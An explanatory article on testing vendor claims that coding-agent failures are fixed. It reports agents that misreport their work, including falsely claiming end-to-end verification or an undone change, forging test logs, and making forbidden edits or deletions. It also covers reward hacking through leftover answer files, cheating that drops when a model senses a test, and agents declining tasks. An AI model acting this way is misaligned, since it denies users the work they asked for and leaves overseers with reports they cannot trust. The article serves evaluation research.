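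Aley's *How to Catch AI-Generated Code Regressions Before They Ship*, published on Curtail's site, describes a simple method: record the traffic that existing tests generate, replay it against the old and new versions, and compare every field of every response. A team could write a basic version itself, but the evidence doesn't include a comparison with an agent given the output of such a home-made test. Curtail's two-session demonstration comes closest, since the slower session had raw traffic replay, but two sessions are too few to settle the question. The evidence so far shows that agents benefit from an accurate account of what is broken, but not whether they need Curtail's product to get one.

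#### Who ran the tests

Curtail measured the 88 models itself. It ran an earlier study of 17 models jointly with the Air Force Research Laboratory in April and May 2026. Curtail discloses that it fully funded that study, that the corresponding authors work for the company, and that it has a financial interest in the technology. The Air Force approved the study for public release, but that doesn't mean it endorsed the numbers. The study's summary reports cost and bugs fixed, so it doesn't independently support the claim about unintended changes. Curtail has published the study's benchmark, the data from each trial and the analysis scripts, so an outsider could repeat it.

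Curtail also admits that its software failed to preserve the models' reasoning between tool calls in earlier trials run through the models' APIs. Curtail has not repeated those trials and doesn't know how much the flaw mattered. The flaw might have hurt the unaided agents more, since they had more searching to do.

The most important qualification appears below the headline: "Zero observed changes is not a guarantee on future code." That sentence reduces the claim to "not seen in our tests", the weakest of the four grades. The evidence supports a large reduction on this benchmark, for agents that receive an accurate report of the bugs. This is good reason for a team with recorded traffic to try ReGrade while continuing, for now, to check for unintended changes.

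### A reduction with its remainder

Anthropic has published a different kind of result about agents that describe unfinished or broken work as done, a failure many developers complain about. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a test of honesty in code summaries. The card shows the percentages in a chart, and *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the digital agency Digital Applied, gives them as follows.

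| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

Anthropic's text is consistent with these figures. It reports rates above 50% for earlier models and describes Mythos 5 as a small regression from Opus 4.8. The fall from 65.2% to 4.6% is a 93% reduction, larger than Curtail's 86%, but Anthropic doesn't say the failure is gone. The figures show that roughly one summary in 22 was still misleading, and that the older Opus 4.8 did at least as well, so most of the improvement can't be credited to Fable 5.

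For the test, Anthropic took transcripts of coding work that contained clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions nobody had approved. It then added a message asking the model to summarise the work, which was either neutral or assumed the job had gone well. Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if the model did not volunteer the failures to the user.

The transcripts came from earlier training runs, and Anthropic selected ones in which the original model had misled the user. This makes the test hard, which is useful for comparing models, but 4.6% is not an estimate of how often Fable 5 misleads people in daily use. Anthropic also notes that the transcripts are shorter than those with similar failures in real use, and that its tests of this kind predict behaviour in long sessions less well, but it believes the relative results carry over to real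 use.

The selection may also exaggerate the improvement. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says it built a different honesty test from cases that Opus 4.6 had got wrong, and that Opus 4.6 scores lower on it for that reason. If the misleading summaries came from the training of Sonnet 4.6 or its close relatives, those models would score lower here for the same reason. In describing the test, Anthropic doesn't identify the original models or give the number of transcripts, and an outsider would need both to check it.

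The card also contains evidence that the failure still occurs in ordinary work. Digital Applied recounts a case from Anthropic's use of a near-final version of Mythos 5. The agent rebuilt a revenue workflow, ran several static checks (checks that read the code without executing it) and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end", though it had never run the workflow. The user ran it immediately, and it failed. One case can't show how often this happens, but it would refute any claim that the model never does it.

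#### Whether later cards update the figure

Neither of the next two cards repeats the test under that name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a related test, in which the model analyses data that has a planted flaw or that existing code handles badly. Opus 5 identified the problem every time, as had Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. This test covers mistakes already present in someone else's work, and a model could report those reliably while glossing over its own.

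Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives a figure for models lying about their own work. An automated classifier searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. It flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6 in the same training environments.

The 4.6% and 0.18% rates aren't directly comparable, because the summary test uses only transcripts chosen to tempt a model into a misleading report, whereas the classifier searches all kinds of training episodes. Anthropic also built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it will miss subtler ones. It is more useful to compare models within each measure. On the summary test, Fable 5's rate is about a fourteenth of Sonnet 4.6's. On the classifier's measure, Mythos 5.1's rate is about two-fifths of Fable 5's. Both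 comparisons support the claim of improvement, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

#### What outside testers found

*Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) describes an outside test for the security company Endor Labs, published a day after Fable 5's release. Compagna's team ran the model in Claude Code on 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws and confirmed cheating on 38 of them. In 33 of those cases, the model reproduced a fix it had seen in training. This is a serious reason for caution about the model's benchmark scores. But the team did not measure whether the model's summaries were honest, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the 4.6%.

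The most relevant outside evidence concerns a later model, Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran it on tasks that offer a chance to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. In runs marked as cheating, Fable described its solutions using numbers that differed from those in the code, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did. Its explanations were so plausible that when peralice first skimmed these runs, the graders seemed to be at fault.

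peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. It still exposes a weakness in any honesty test whose grader compares the summary with the transcript alone, because the grader may believe a false account that fits the rest of the conversation. Someone has to compare the account with the code.

peralice also found that a single sentence could change the result. In one environment designed as a trap, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A vendor's low failure rate may therefore reflect partly how the model behaves when it recognises a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 measures how often the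 model recognises tests but says little about how much this changes its behaviour. For a tester, the second figure matters more.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its reasons

An outside reviewer may accept a vendor's conclusion and still find fault with the argument for it. The reasons a conclusion is true determine how long it will stay true. If an agent has stopped deleting files only because the harness no longer lets it, the vendor's claim is true, but the failure could return when a developer grants the permission.

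In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the company's decision that the new model did not cross its second threshold for help with biological weapons, but says Anthropic should make clear what score would have crossed it. The same objection applies to any vendor that publishes a number and declares it low enough. Unless the vendor set its limit before the test, it could have chosen one that the result would meet.

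### Legal research tools and advertising law

Most outside testers have only the product itself. That was enough for Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, who in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested AI legal research tools. The makers had said that the tools avoided or eliminated hallucinations. The tools look up legal documents before they answer, which was supposed to keep them from inventing law.

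Researchers put more than 200 legal questions to AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, so the vendors had a real improvement to advertise but overstated it.

The dispute was partly about wording. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it. The narrow promise about links could therefore be true even if the answer misled the lawyer. The study's results also depended on which tools the researchers could access. Thomson Reuters did not initially give them its main Westlaw tool, so they tested a sister product. When they later tested the Westlaw tool, it had the highest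 hallucination rate of the three.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rules against deceptive advertising, requires a vendor to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. Tests first run after a customer complains do not meet this requirement. If the advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as test results, the vendor must have at least that much.

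The FTC applied the rule to an AI product in 2025, in a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate and said it had been developed on a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the model behind the detector was trained or tuned only for academic writing, and independent testing on general-purpose text found it 53% accurate, little better than chance. The FTC's order required Workado to have reliable evidence before claiming that its detectors were effective, and to keep that evidence.

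## Reproducing the failure and testing with and without the fix

When the published evidence doesn't settle a claim, the tester has to run the tool. The tester first runs a task on a version known to have the failure, as a positive control, and then runs the same task on the version the vendor describes as fixed. If the failure appears only in the control, the fix may be the reason. If it appears in neither version, the test shows only that this task doesn't trigger it.

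In Rubino's test of DepScope's package lookup, one model failed in 87% of trials without the service, so the test can detect the failure. Another model never failed even without the service, so its clean result is no evidence that the service works.

### Clean results that lack a positive control

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) reports "0% recurrence" for nine kinds of error across 74 exposures over four weeks. Whenever a reviewer caught the agent making a mistake that could happen again, the team added a written rule against it.

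Each working session after the team added a rule counts as one exposure here, whether or not the agent had occasion to make the error. A rule from the first of the 11 sessions therefore has ten exposures, although only four of the sessions were mainly about writing code. The study also has no comparison without the rules. If an error normally occurred in one session in twenty, ten sessions in a row would be free of it about 60% of the time even without a rule. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge the missing baseline and call the result observational.

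A comparison group doesn't help if the failure never occurs in it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, four agents wrote code with and without a rule file, and automatic checkers searched it for certain kinds of bug. The checkers flagged 31 places, but all were false alarms. Since neither group contained a real bug of those kinds, the experiment could not have shown that the file prevents them.

*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested whether agents would follow the researchers' preferred convention for formatting data in a project where all six existing endpoints (the points at which a program accepts requests) did the opposite. The control reproduced the failure: without guidance, the agents followed the convention in 0 of 60 trials. With a written rule, they followed it in 59 of 60. Because the agents failed in every trial without the rule, its effect is clear without a statistical test.

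A tester who can't reproduce a failure should report the result as inconclusive. The task may lack whatever triggered the failure, or the failure may be too rare to appear in a handful of trials. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, the tester can't use it as a control but can still compare the current model with and without the fix. If the failure appears in neither case, there is no evidence that the task could ever have produced it.

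### Replaying a past failure

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (October 2026), the independent researcher Hassan Hassanzadeh Aliabadi describes a way to test old fixes that is practical for one person. The method is a replay, in which the agent attempts the original task again from the project's earlier state. The steps are as follows.

1. Restore the project to its state just before the failure. Version-control software such as git keeps the earlier states. (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used the state just before the fix, which is easier to find but may already contain notes about the failure.)
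2. Make two copies and add the fix to one of them, changing nothing else.
3. Remove anything that would reveal to the agent which copy it has or what the right answer is. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi gave both copies the same neutral commit message and cut their links to the online repository. For their own benchmark, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, deleted each project's change history as well.
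4. Give the agent the original request and run it several times in each copy, starting from a clean copy each time.
5. Repeat the runs on older and newer models.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's main replay consisted of 30 runs, which took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

Restoring the files does not restore everything the agent can see. The agents in these runs read the date from the computer's clock, so deadlines in the old files looked imminent. A project rule required agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was close, and in 7 of the 30 runs the agent declined the task for that reason. Setting the system clock to a false date would have prevented this.

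Step 2 is harder than it looks with a rule file, because the file adds several hundred words to everything the model reads, and that extra text might change the model's behaviour regardless of its content. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* controlled for this with a third group of agents that received a neutral file of the same length. Codex CLI lost about a third of its hidden-test score with the rule file but scored 100% with the neutral one, so the drop came from the rules themselves.

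The tester also has to know that the agent receives the rule in the "with" runs and not in the "without" runs. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) removed the project's own AGENTS.md in every condition, so that the agent received only the guidance the researchers supplied. If a second copy of the rule remains in a subfolder or in the developer's personal settings, the agent still receives it in the "without" runs.

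### Old and new models, with and without the fix

Running both copies on an old and a new model gives four combinations.

| Combination | If the failure occurs | If it does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, no fix | The positive control has worked | The replay may lack the trigger, so clean results elsewhere mean little |
| Old model, with fix | The fix is not enough on this model | The fix works on this model, provided the control failed |
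| New model, no fix | The new model still has the failure | The new model may avoid it unaided |
| New model, with fix | The failure survives both changes, which refutes a claim of elimination | The claim has passed, and the other runs indicate what to credit |

If the failure occurs on both models without the fix and on neither with it, the fix is preventing the failure, and the team has to keep it. If the failure occurs on the old model with or without the fix, but never on the new model, the new model is preventing it, and the team could delete the fix. If the failure occurs only on the old model without the fix, either the fix or the new model is enough to prevent it. If the failure occurs only with the fix present, the fix is doing harm, as the rule file did to Codex CLI.

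Each combination produces a failure rate, and with few runs the rates can differ by chance. The harness also has to stay the same throughout, so a tester can't simply compare the old product with the new one when the vendor has changed the model and the system prompt together, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.

### Five failures replayed

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed failures from a personal repository of notes and small scripts for job applications, language study and household administration. Three agent tools edited the repository daily. Over about six weeks in September and October 2026, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged every repeatable failure and its fix, and later assembled a ledger of 118 failures.

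In 39 of the 118 cases, a failure of the same kind happened again after the fix. In 8 it did not, and the outcome of the other 71 is unknown. The failure came back in 83% of the cases with known outcomes, but this overstates how often fixes fail. One repetition was enough to count as a recurrence, while a failure counted as gone only after at least seven days without a repetition, and 53 of the unknown cases were too recent for that. Also, in 57 of the 118 cases, the "fix" only corrected the affected document and added no rule or check that could have prevented the next mistake.

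The most common failure, with 48 cases, was documentation that no longer matched the files it described. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found 35 of those cases in one day by running two audits of the whole repository. Excluding that day, the count is 13 out of 83, so the ledger partly reflects how thoroughly its author searched.

For the replay, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi chose five failures with a clear trigger and a self-contained fix, and ran each task on Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times per copy.

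| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving counts out of date after adding a skill | Automatic check before each commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Putting an em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check before each commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping uncommitted notes with a git reset | Hook that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
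| Overestimating a task's running time at least twofold | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

The agent finished four of the five tasks. In the first row, a third run with the fix also declined the task. In three of the four finished tasks, the failure did not occur with or without its fix. This is the basis for the paper's conclusion that rules can remain in place after the failures they were written for have stopped occurring.

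The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears in the table. In the cover-letter task, both copies still contained a written ban on em-dashes, so the replay tested only the automatic check. In the git task, the agent saved the notes safely every time and never tried the dangerous command, so the hook had nothing to block. Only the reversed-decision task both removed a written rule and reached the point where that rule would have mattered.

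That task had no positive control. The original failures happened on Claude Opus models and in Antigravity, Google's agent tool, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did not replay the reversed decision on either. Sonnet 5.5 may be better at checking the latest entry first, or the reconstructed request may have lacked some detail that had misled the original agent. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi says the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

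The strongest result is for the out-of-date counts. The failure occurred in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two runs with it. If the check made no difference, this split would still happen by chance one time in ten. But the logs also record that the check blocked the first attempt to commit and printed the wrong lines, which the agent then corrected. This is separate evidence that the check prevented the failure, and it makes chance a poor explanation for the difference.

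Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed two of the tasks on other models. Without the automatic check, Sonnet 4.5 put an em-dash in one of three cover letters. Sonnet 5 used an em-dash with the check in place, and the check rejected it. Sonnet 4.5 overestimated running times in two of three runs without the written rule and in two of three with it. The failure therefore appeared without the rule, and the rule made no visible difference. It remains unknown whether newer Claude models also overestimate, because Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 declined that task every time.

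#### How much an audit misses

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tested the repository's monthly audit, in which an agent checks the documentation for outdated statements. The test used a snapshot with 47 real outdated statements and 20 planted errors. A single audit by Sonnet 5.5 found 49.6% of the real ones on average, and three audits together found 63.8%. Nine audits by three models all missed the same 12 of the 47.

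At least 93% of the audits' findings in every run were correct. The findings of such an audit are therefore trustworthy, but a short list of them doesn't mean that the documentation has few problems. Similarly, a vendor whose detector finds half of the failures will report half the true failure rate.

Planted errors were much easier to find. Sonnet 5.5 caught 80% of them, so a tester who used only planted errors would have overrated the audit. Even the figure for real errors may be too high, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47.

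All of this evidence comes from one repository, and one person designed it, wrote most of the fixes, chose the failures to replay and approved the answer key. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi calls the results exploratory. Other teams will find the study's method more useful than its percentages, since they can replay their own failures the same way for a few dollars.

### Controlled evidence on rule files

In several larger studies, researchers have compared agents with and without rule files. Some measured whether agents follow the rules, others measured whether the work improves, and the results differ.

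Agents usually follow a concrete instruction. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the project's instruction file mentioned it and less than once in a hundred tasks when it didn't. In *Precedent or Intent?*, a rule worked 60 times out of 60 whether it was in the task description or in a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file. According to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), a study by McMillan found that a file's format and length had little effect on compliance, but that agents complied less as interactions grew longer.

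Following more instructions did not make the agents noticeably better at their tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files written by a model lowered it by 2%. Either difference could be due to chance. The model-written files also raised costs by 23%, partly because the agents followed them and so ran more tests and read more of the project.

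In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and the median output fell by 17%. They checked 50 results for obvious failures but did not otherwise grade whether the code was correct, so some of the saving could have come from the agent skipping necessary work.

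The disagreement about cost probably comes more from the tasks and files than from the agent, because Codex with a closely related model became more expensive in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines and only files that described the project's structure and conventions.

#### Random rules and a shared baseline

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested whether the content of the rules matters. They first ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6, without rules, three times on each of 500 SWE-bench tasks. They kept the 58 tasks that the agent solved once or twice, because a task it always or never solves can't show whether rules help.

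On those 58 tasks, the agent solved 50.0% without rules. It solved 63.8% with either carefully chosen rules or rule files picked at random from GitHub. Rules for the wrong programming domain did slightly better than rules for the right one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having any rules at all puts the model into a more careful mode.

They acknowledge that no single comparison with the baseline was statistically significant, and rely instead on all seven kinds of rule file having beaten it. But those seven comparisons share one set of runs without rules, and an unlucky set would make all seven look good. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved an average of 60.3% without rules over three rounds. Only two of the seven kinds of file did better than that figure, one matched it and four did worse.

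The study therefore gives little reason to think that any of these rule files improved the success rate. A team testing its own file has good reason to include unrelated rules as a comparison, because if a vendor's rules do no better than unrelated ones, their wording can't have fixed the failure.

A narrower experiment tested a rule against the unrelated edits Karpathy complained about. Zhang and colleagues removed rules one at a time from a set of 18, and removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered the success rate by 20 points, more than removing any other rule. With 18 rules tested, one large drop could be luck. They also counted solved tasks rather than unrelated edits, so the result doesn't show whether the rule prevents those edits.

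#### Turning rules into checks

In an experiment on 300 tasks in *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026), automatic checks raised compliance, the share of final patches that broke no rule, from 67.0% to 88.3%. If an AGENTS.md file forbids a command, for example, the system blocks that command and tells the agent why. With the checks, the agent had up to five rounds of correction. When a second model criticised the patches instead, compliance was 50.3%, lower than with the written instructions alone.

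The same checks were used to correct the agent and to score its work, which biases the results in the system's favour. When people examined a sample of the reported violations, 82.8% were correct, so some of the improvement may come from agents learning to satisfy a faulty check. The projects' own tests are a more independent measure, and they also showed an improvement, with the agent solving 172 tasks with the checks and 159 without them.

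Sharma found that all the remaining violations concerned coding style. The checks had removed every detected violation of the rules about commands and how parts of the project may depend on each other. A vendor could reasonably use this evidence to claim that it had eliminated a forbidden command, but not that it had eliminated bad style.

### The same model in different harnesses

A replay result applies to the model and harness that produced it. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three models in each of six harnesses on the same 100 tasks, for a total of 1,800 runs. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in the harness OpenHands and 19 in AutoCodeRover. It solved only 22 in SWE-agent, where GLM-4.7-Flash solved 51, its joint best result.

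The kind of failure also changed. Zhao and colleagues sorted the unsuccessful runs by cause. One cause was looping until the run stalled or its budget ran out. Their percentages for this failure convert to the following counts.

| Model and harness | Runs out of 100 that looped or ran out of budget |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-agent | About 74 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands | About 12 |
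| GLM-4.7-Flash in SWE-agent | About 17 |
| Devstral-Small in SWE-agent | About 17 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next did poorly in SWE-agent, but the model did much better in a different harness, and the harness did much better with a different model. Someone who had tested only that pairing could have wrongly blamed either one. A vendor could likewise fix the looping in one pairing but not in another. A team should therefore try to reproduce its failure in the pairing it uses, even if the vendor's own test was sound.

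The size of these differences may be different for the leading commercial models, because the study tested only three small models that a company can run on its own hardware. Zhao and colleagues also made only one attempt per task, and the harnesses had different time and step limits, which affects how many runs count as out of budget. Differences of a few tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between 74 and 12 is unlikely to be.

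### Why striking failures look better the second time

People tend to rerun the failures they remember, which biases the result. Suppose a tool fails at random in one run out of five on each of 100 tasks. After one run of each task, it will have failed on about 20. If a tester reruns those 20 without changing anything, about four will fail again. A developer who had installed an add-on with no effect between the two rounds would see failures drop by about 80% and might credit the add-on.

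A task lands on the list of failures partly because the tool is bad at it and partly through bad luck, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also works in reverse, so tasks chosen because they went well tend to do worse when rerun. Zhang and colleagues picked 17 tasks that Claude Code had solved reliably without rules. When they reran these, still without rules, it solved 15. They then tried 18 rules one at a time, and 14 of them seemed to break at least two tasks, but the rerun without rules had also lost two. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues treat those results as only suggestive.

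The original incident therefore can't serve as the "before" measurement. The tester needs new runs without the fix, made at the same time as the runs with it, so that luck affects both groups equally. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay included such runs and shows why they are needed. If each of those failures had originally occurred in one run out of five, a task would have produced three clean runs without its fix about half the time, even if the model had not improved.

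## Choosing test cases that can still trigger the failure

A replay tests only one incident in one project, so if the agent passes, the vendor may have fixed the failure in general or only that instance of it. To find out which, the tester needs cases that differ from the incident in planned ways, and each case must still be able to trigger the failure.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) shows how much a test's result can depend on whether the task gives an opportunity for the failure. The researchers looked for reward hacking, which means passing a task's check without doing the task. The detector flagged most runs on one task, but on another, which used the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, no run by any agent contained reward hacking. A tester who used only the mathematics task would have concluded that none of the agents had the problem.

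### One incident, five kinds of case

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a failure that a developer reported in September 2025. The developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on the hosting platform Cloudflare Workers and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed the configuration file `wrangler.toml` anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely reported that it had undone the change. It also added a library without checking that it works on Cloudflare, and the service crashed.

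This report contains three failures: a forbidden edit, a false report and an unchecked library. Each needs its own test case. For the forbidden edit, the tester builds a small project with a similar configuration file and asks for a new feature under the same instruction. The tester then compares every existing file before and after the run and counts any difference as a failure.

A test for the false report needs a different starting point, because an agent that doesn't change the file has nothing to undo. The tester changes the file beforehand, asks the agent to restore it, and compares the agent's report with the actual file.

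The tester can then extend the case about forbidden edits as follows.

| Kind of case | Example | What a pass adds |
|---|---|---|
| Original incident | The same request and instruction on a copy of the reported project | The agent avoids the failure in the situation the developer reported |
| Close variant | Another hosting service, different file names, and the instruction in other words | The fix doesn't depend on the details of the report |
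| Harder variant | The same kind of feature in a larger project, with twice as much code to read | The fix holds when following the instruction takes more work |
| Longer chain | The feature is the fifth of six, and the developer gave the instruction before the first | The agent still follows the instruction late in a session |
| Impossible task | The feature can't work unless `wrangler.toml` changes | The agent reports the conflict instead of breaking the instruction or pretending to have finished |

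If a tool passes tests of the original incident and its close variants but fails in larger projects, the vendor's fix is real but limited in scope, and the tester can narrow the claim to the cases that passed.

Close variants are the easiest cases to write, but a careless change can remove the trigger. For example, if the new project keeps its settings somewhere the agent can't reach, the agent can't make the forbidden edit. Each variant therefore needs its own positive control. Small changes in wording are also worth testing as separate variants, since adding one sentence sharply reduced Fable 5.2's cheating in peralice's test.

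### What developers report

Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 issues from the GitHub trackers of 13 AI coding systems. They used a vote among three models to select the issues that described safety failures, which left 789. People then reviewed those and confirmed 547. The researchers sorted the confirmed failures into 33 types, and one incident could belong to several.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
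|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Deleting code or data without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Getting round access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Losing track of earlier context | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence of doing it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forging evidence, such as test logs | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presenting unverified work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
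| Exposing passwords or other secrets | 44 | 8.0% |

More than 65% of the 547 incidents happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical severity. A tester looking for similar failures should favour tasks where the agent can change files and settings over tasks where it only reads or explains.

According to Al Hasan and Biswas, SWE-bench and similar benchmarks mainly check whether the agent solved the problem, and rarely check whether it broke an instruction, damaged the project, exposed a secret or ran up a bill. In one incident, Claude Code set up a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400. The database worked, so a test of its function would have passed. A useful test case therefore records the final result, the files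 the agent changed, the commands it ran and what it told the user.

The 547 incidents are a good source of test cases, but they can't reliably show how often failures happen. People are more likely to report visible and severe failures on trackers, and nobody counted the sessions that went well. Bug fixing may account for the most incidents simply because developers use agents for it so often. Package hallucination appears only once, perhaps because people rarely bother to report a failed installation. The incidents also come disproportionately from a few popular tools, such as Claude Code.

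A fall in reports is weak evidence of a fix. Reports of agents losing track of context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Models with longer memories may be responsible, but the researchers can't confirm this because many reports don't give the model version. Reports often omit the exact request too, so the tester has to reconstruct it and confirm the reconstruction with a positive control.

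### Cases the vendor has not seen

A vendor can read every incident on a public tracker, and a responsible vendor will try to fix them. If the tool passes a test based on the original incident, this may show only that the vendor fixed that incident.

*Open-Endedness Bench* reports 24 instances of reward hacking by two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In 22 of them, the agent ran the test, checked which questions had been answered incorrectly, wrote training examples to cover those questions, and ran the test again. A vendor could do much the same in good faith by adding each reported failure to its training data. The tool's score on those failures would then rise whether or not it had improved on similar ones.

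A vendor's fix may cover only the published incidents and not the failure itself. To check, the tester compares the tool's results on those incidents with its results on private cases of equal difficulty. If the tool passes the published cases and fails the private ones, the fix probably covers only the examples. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses the same idea on agents. Its tasks contain a shortcut that works on the public data but not on the held-out data, so an agent that relies on the shortcut scores well only on the public data.

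The two sets need to be equally difficult, because harder private cases would produce the same gap. The tester can check this by running the old version on both sets, where it should fail at similar rates. A team's own unpublished incidents make good private cases. Once the team publishes a case or sends it to the vendor, that case is no longer held out and needs to be replaced. Public benchmarks have a related weakness, since their answers can leak into training data.

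### Harder versions of the same task

A tool may behave well when the honest route is easy but fail when it is long. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. An agent could do each task honestly, or it could skip a required check, read answers left in nearby files or interfere with the measurement. In one log search, the honest route took about eight tool calls, but one run of OpenAI's o3 found a leftover file of answers and finished in two.

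Software rules searched the record of each run for shortcuts. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cases.

Each step had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had more data, misleading extra material, tighter time and memory limits, and additional checks, but the same available shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard versions and 23 on hard ones.

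| Model | Shortcuts taken, standard | Shortcuts taken, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
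| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 took no detected shortcuts on the standard versions but took some on the hard ones. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the shortcut rate rose for all 13 models. If the hard versions made no difference and the models' results were independent, the chance of all 13 rates rising would be about 1 in 8,000. Anthropic could have truthfully said that Sonnet 4.5 took no detected shortcuts in the standard tests, but not that it never takes them.

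Thaman attributes the pattern to shortcuts becoming more attractive as honest work gets harder. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to come across a shortcut. Those extra chances might explain the increase for the models with the highest rates, such as o3, because it was no larger than the increase in tool calls. It is harder to explain the rates for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 this way, because they rose more than fourfold. Under either explanation, testing only easy cases understates the failure rate.

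The results also suggest that later training may affect how often a model takes shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training, but the developers then trained R1-Zero mainly by rewarding good results. R1-Zero took shortcuts more than 20 times as often. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rewards were responsible.

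Changing the environment also had a large effect. When Thaman restricted file access and made the checks stricter, the average rate across the models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed. A vendor could make a real improvement this way without changing the model. But if the test environment is more restricted than the developers' own machines, the test cases may be unable to trigger the failure.

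### Longer chains of steps

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, where each task depended on the previous task's results. The agents rarely took shortcuts in chains of one or two tasks. The rate of shortcuts rose moderately up to four tasks, jumped at five and then levelled off.

The fifth task was also the first that the agents couldn't check themselves, because the grader used data they couldn't see. The jump could therefore come from the length of the chain, the inability to check, or both. A tester can separate these by giving the agent the fifth task by itself. If the agent still fails, the length of the chain is not the main cause. Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model, so the results for any single model are very rough.

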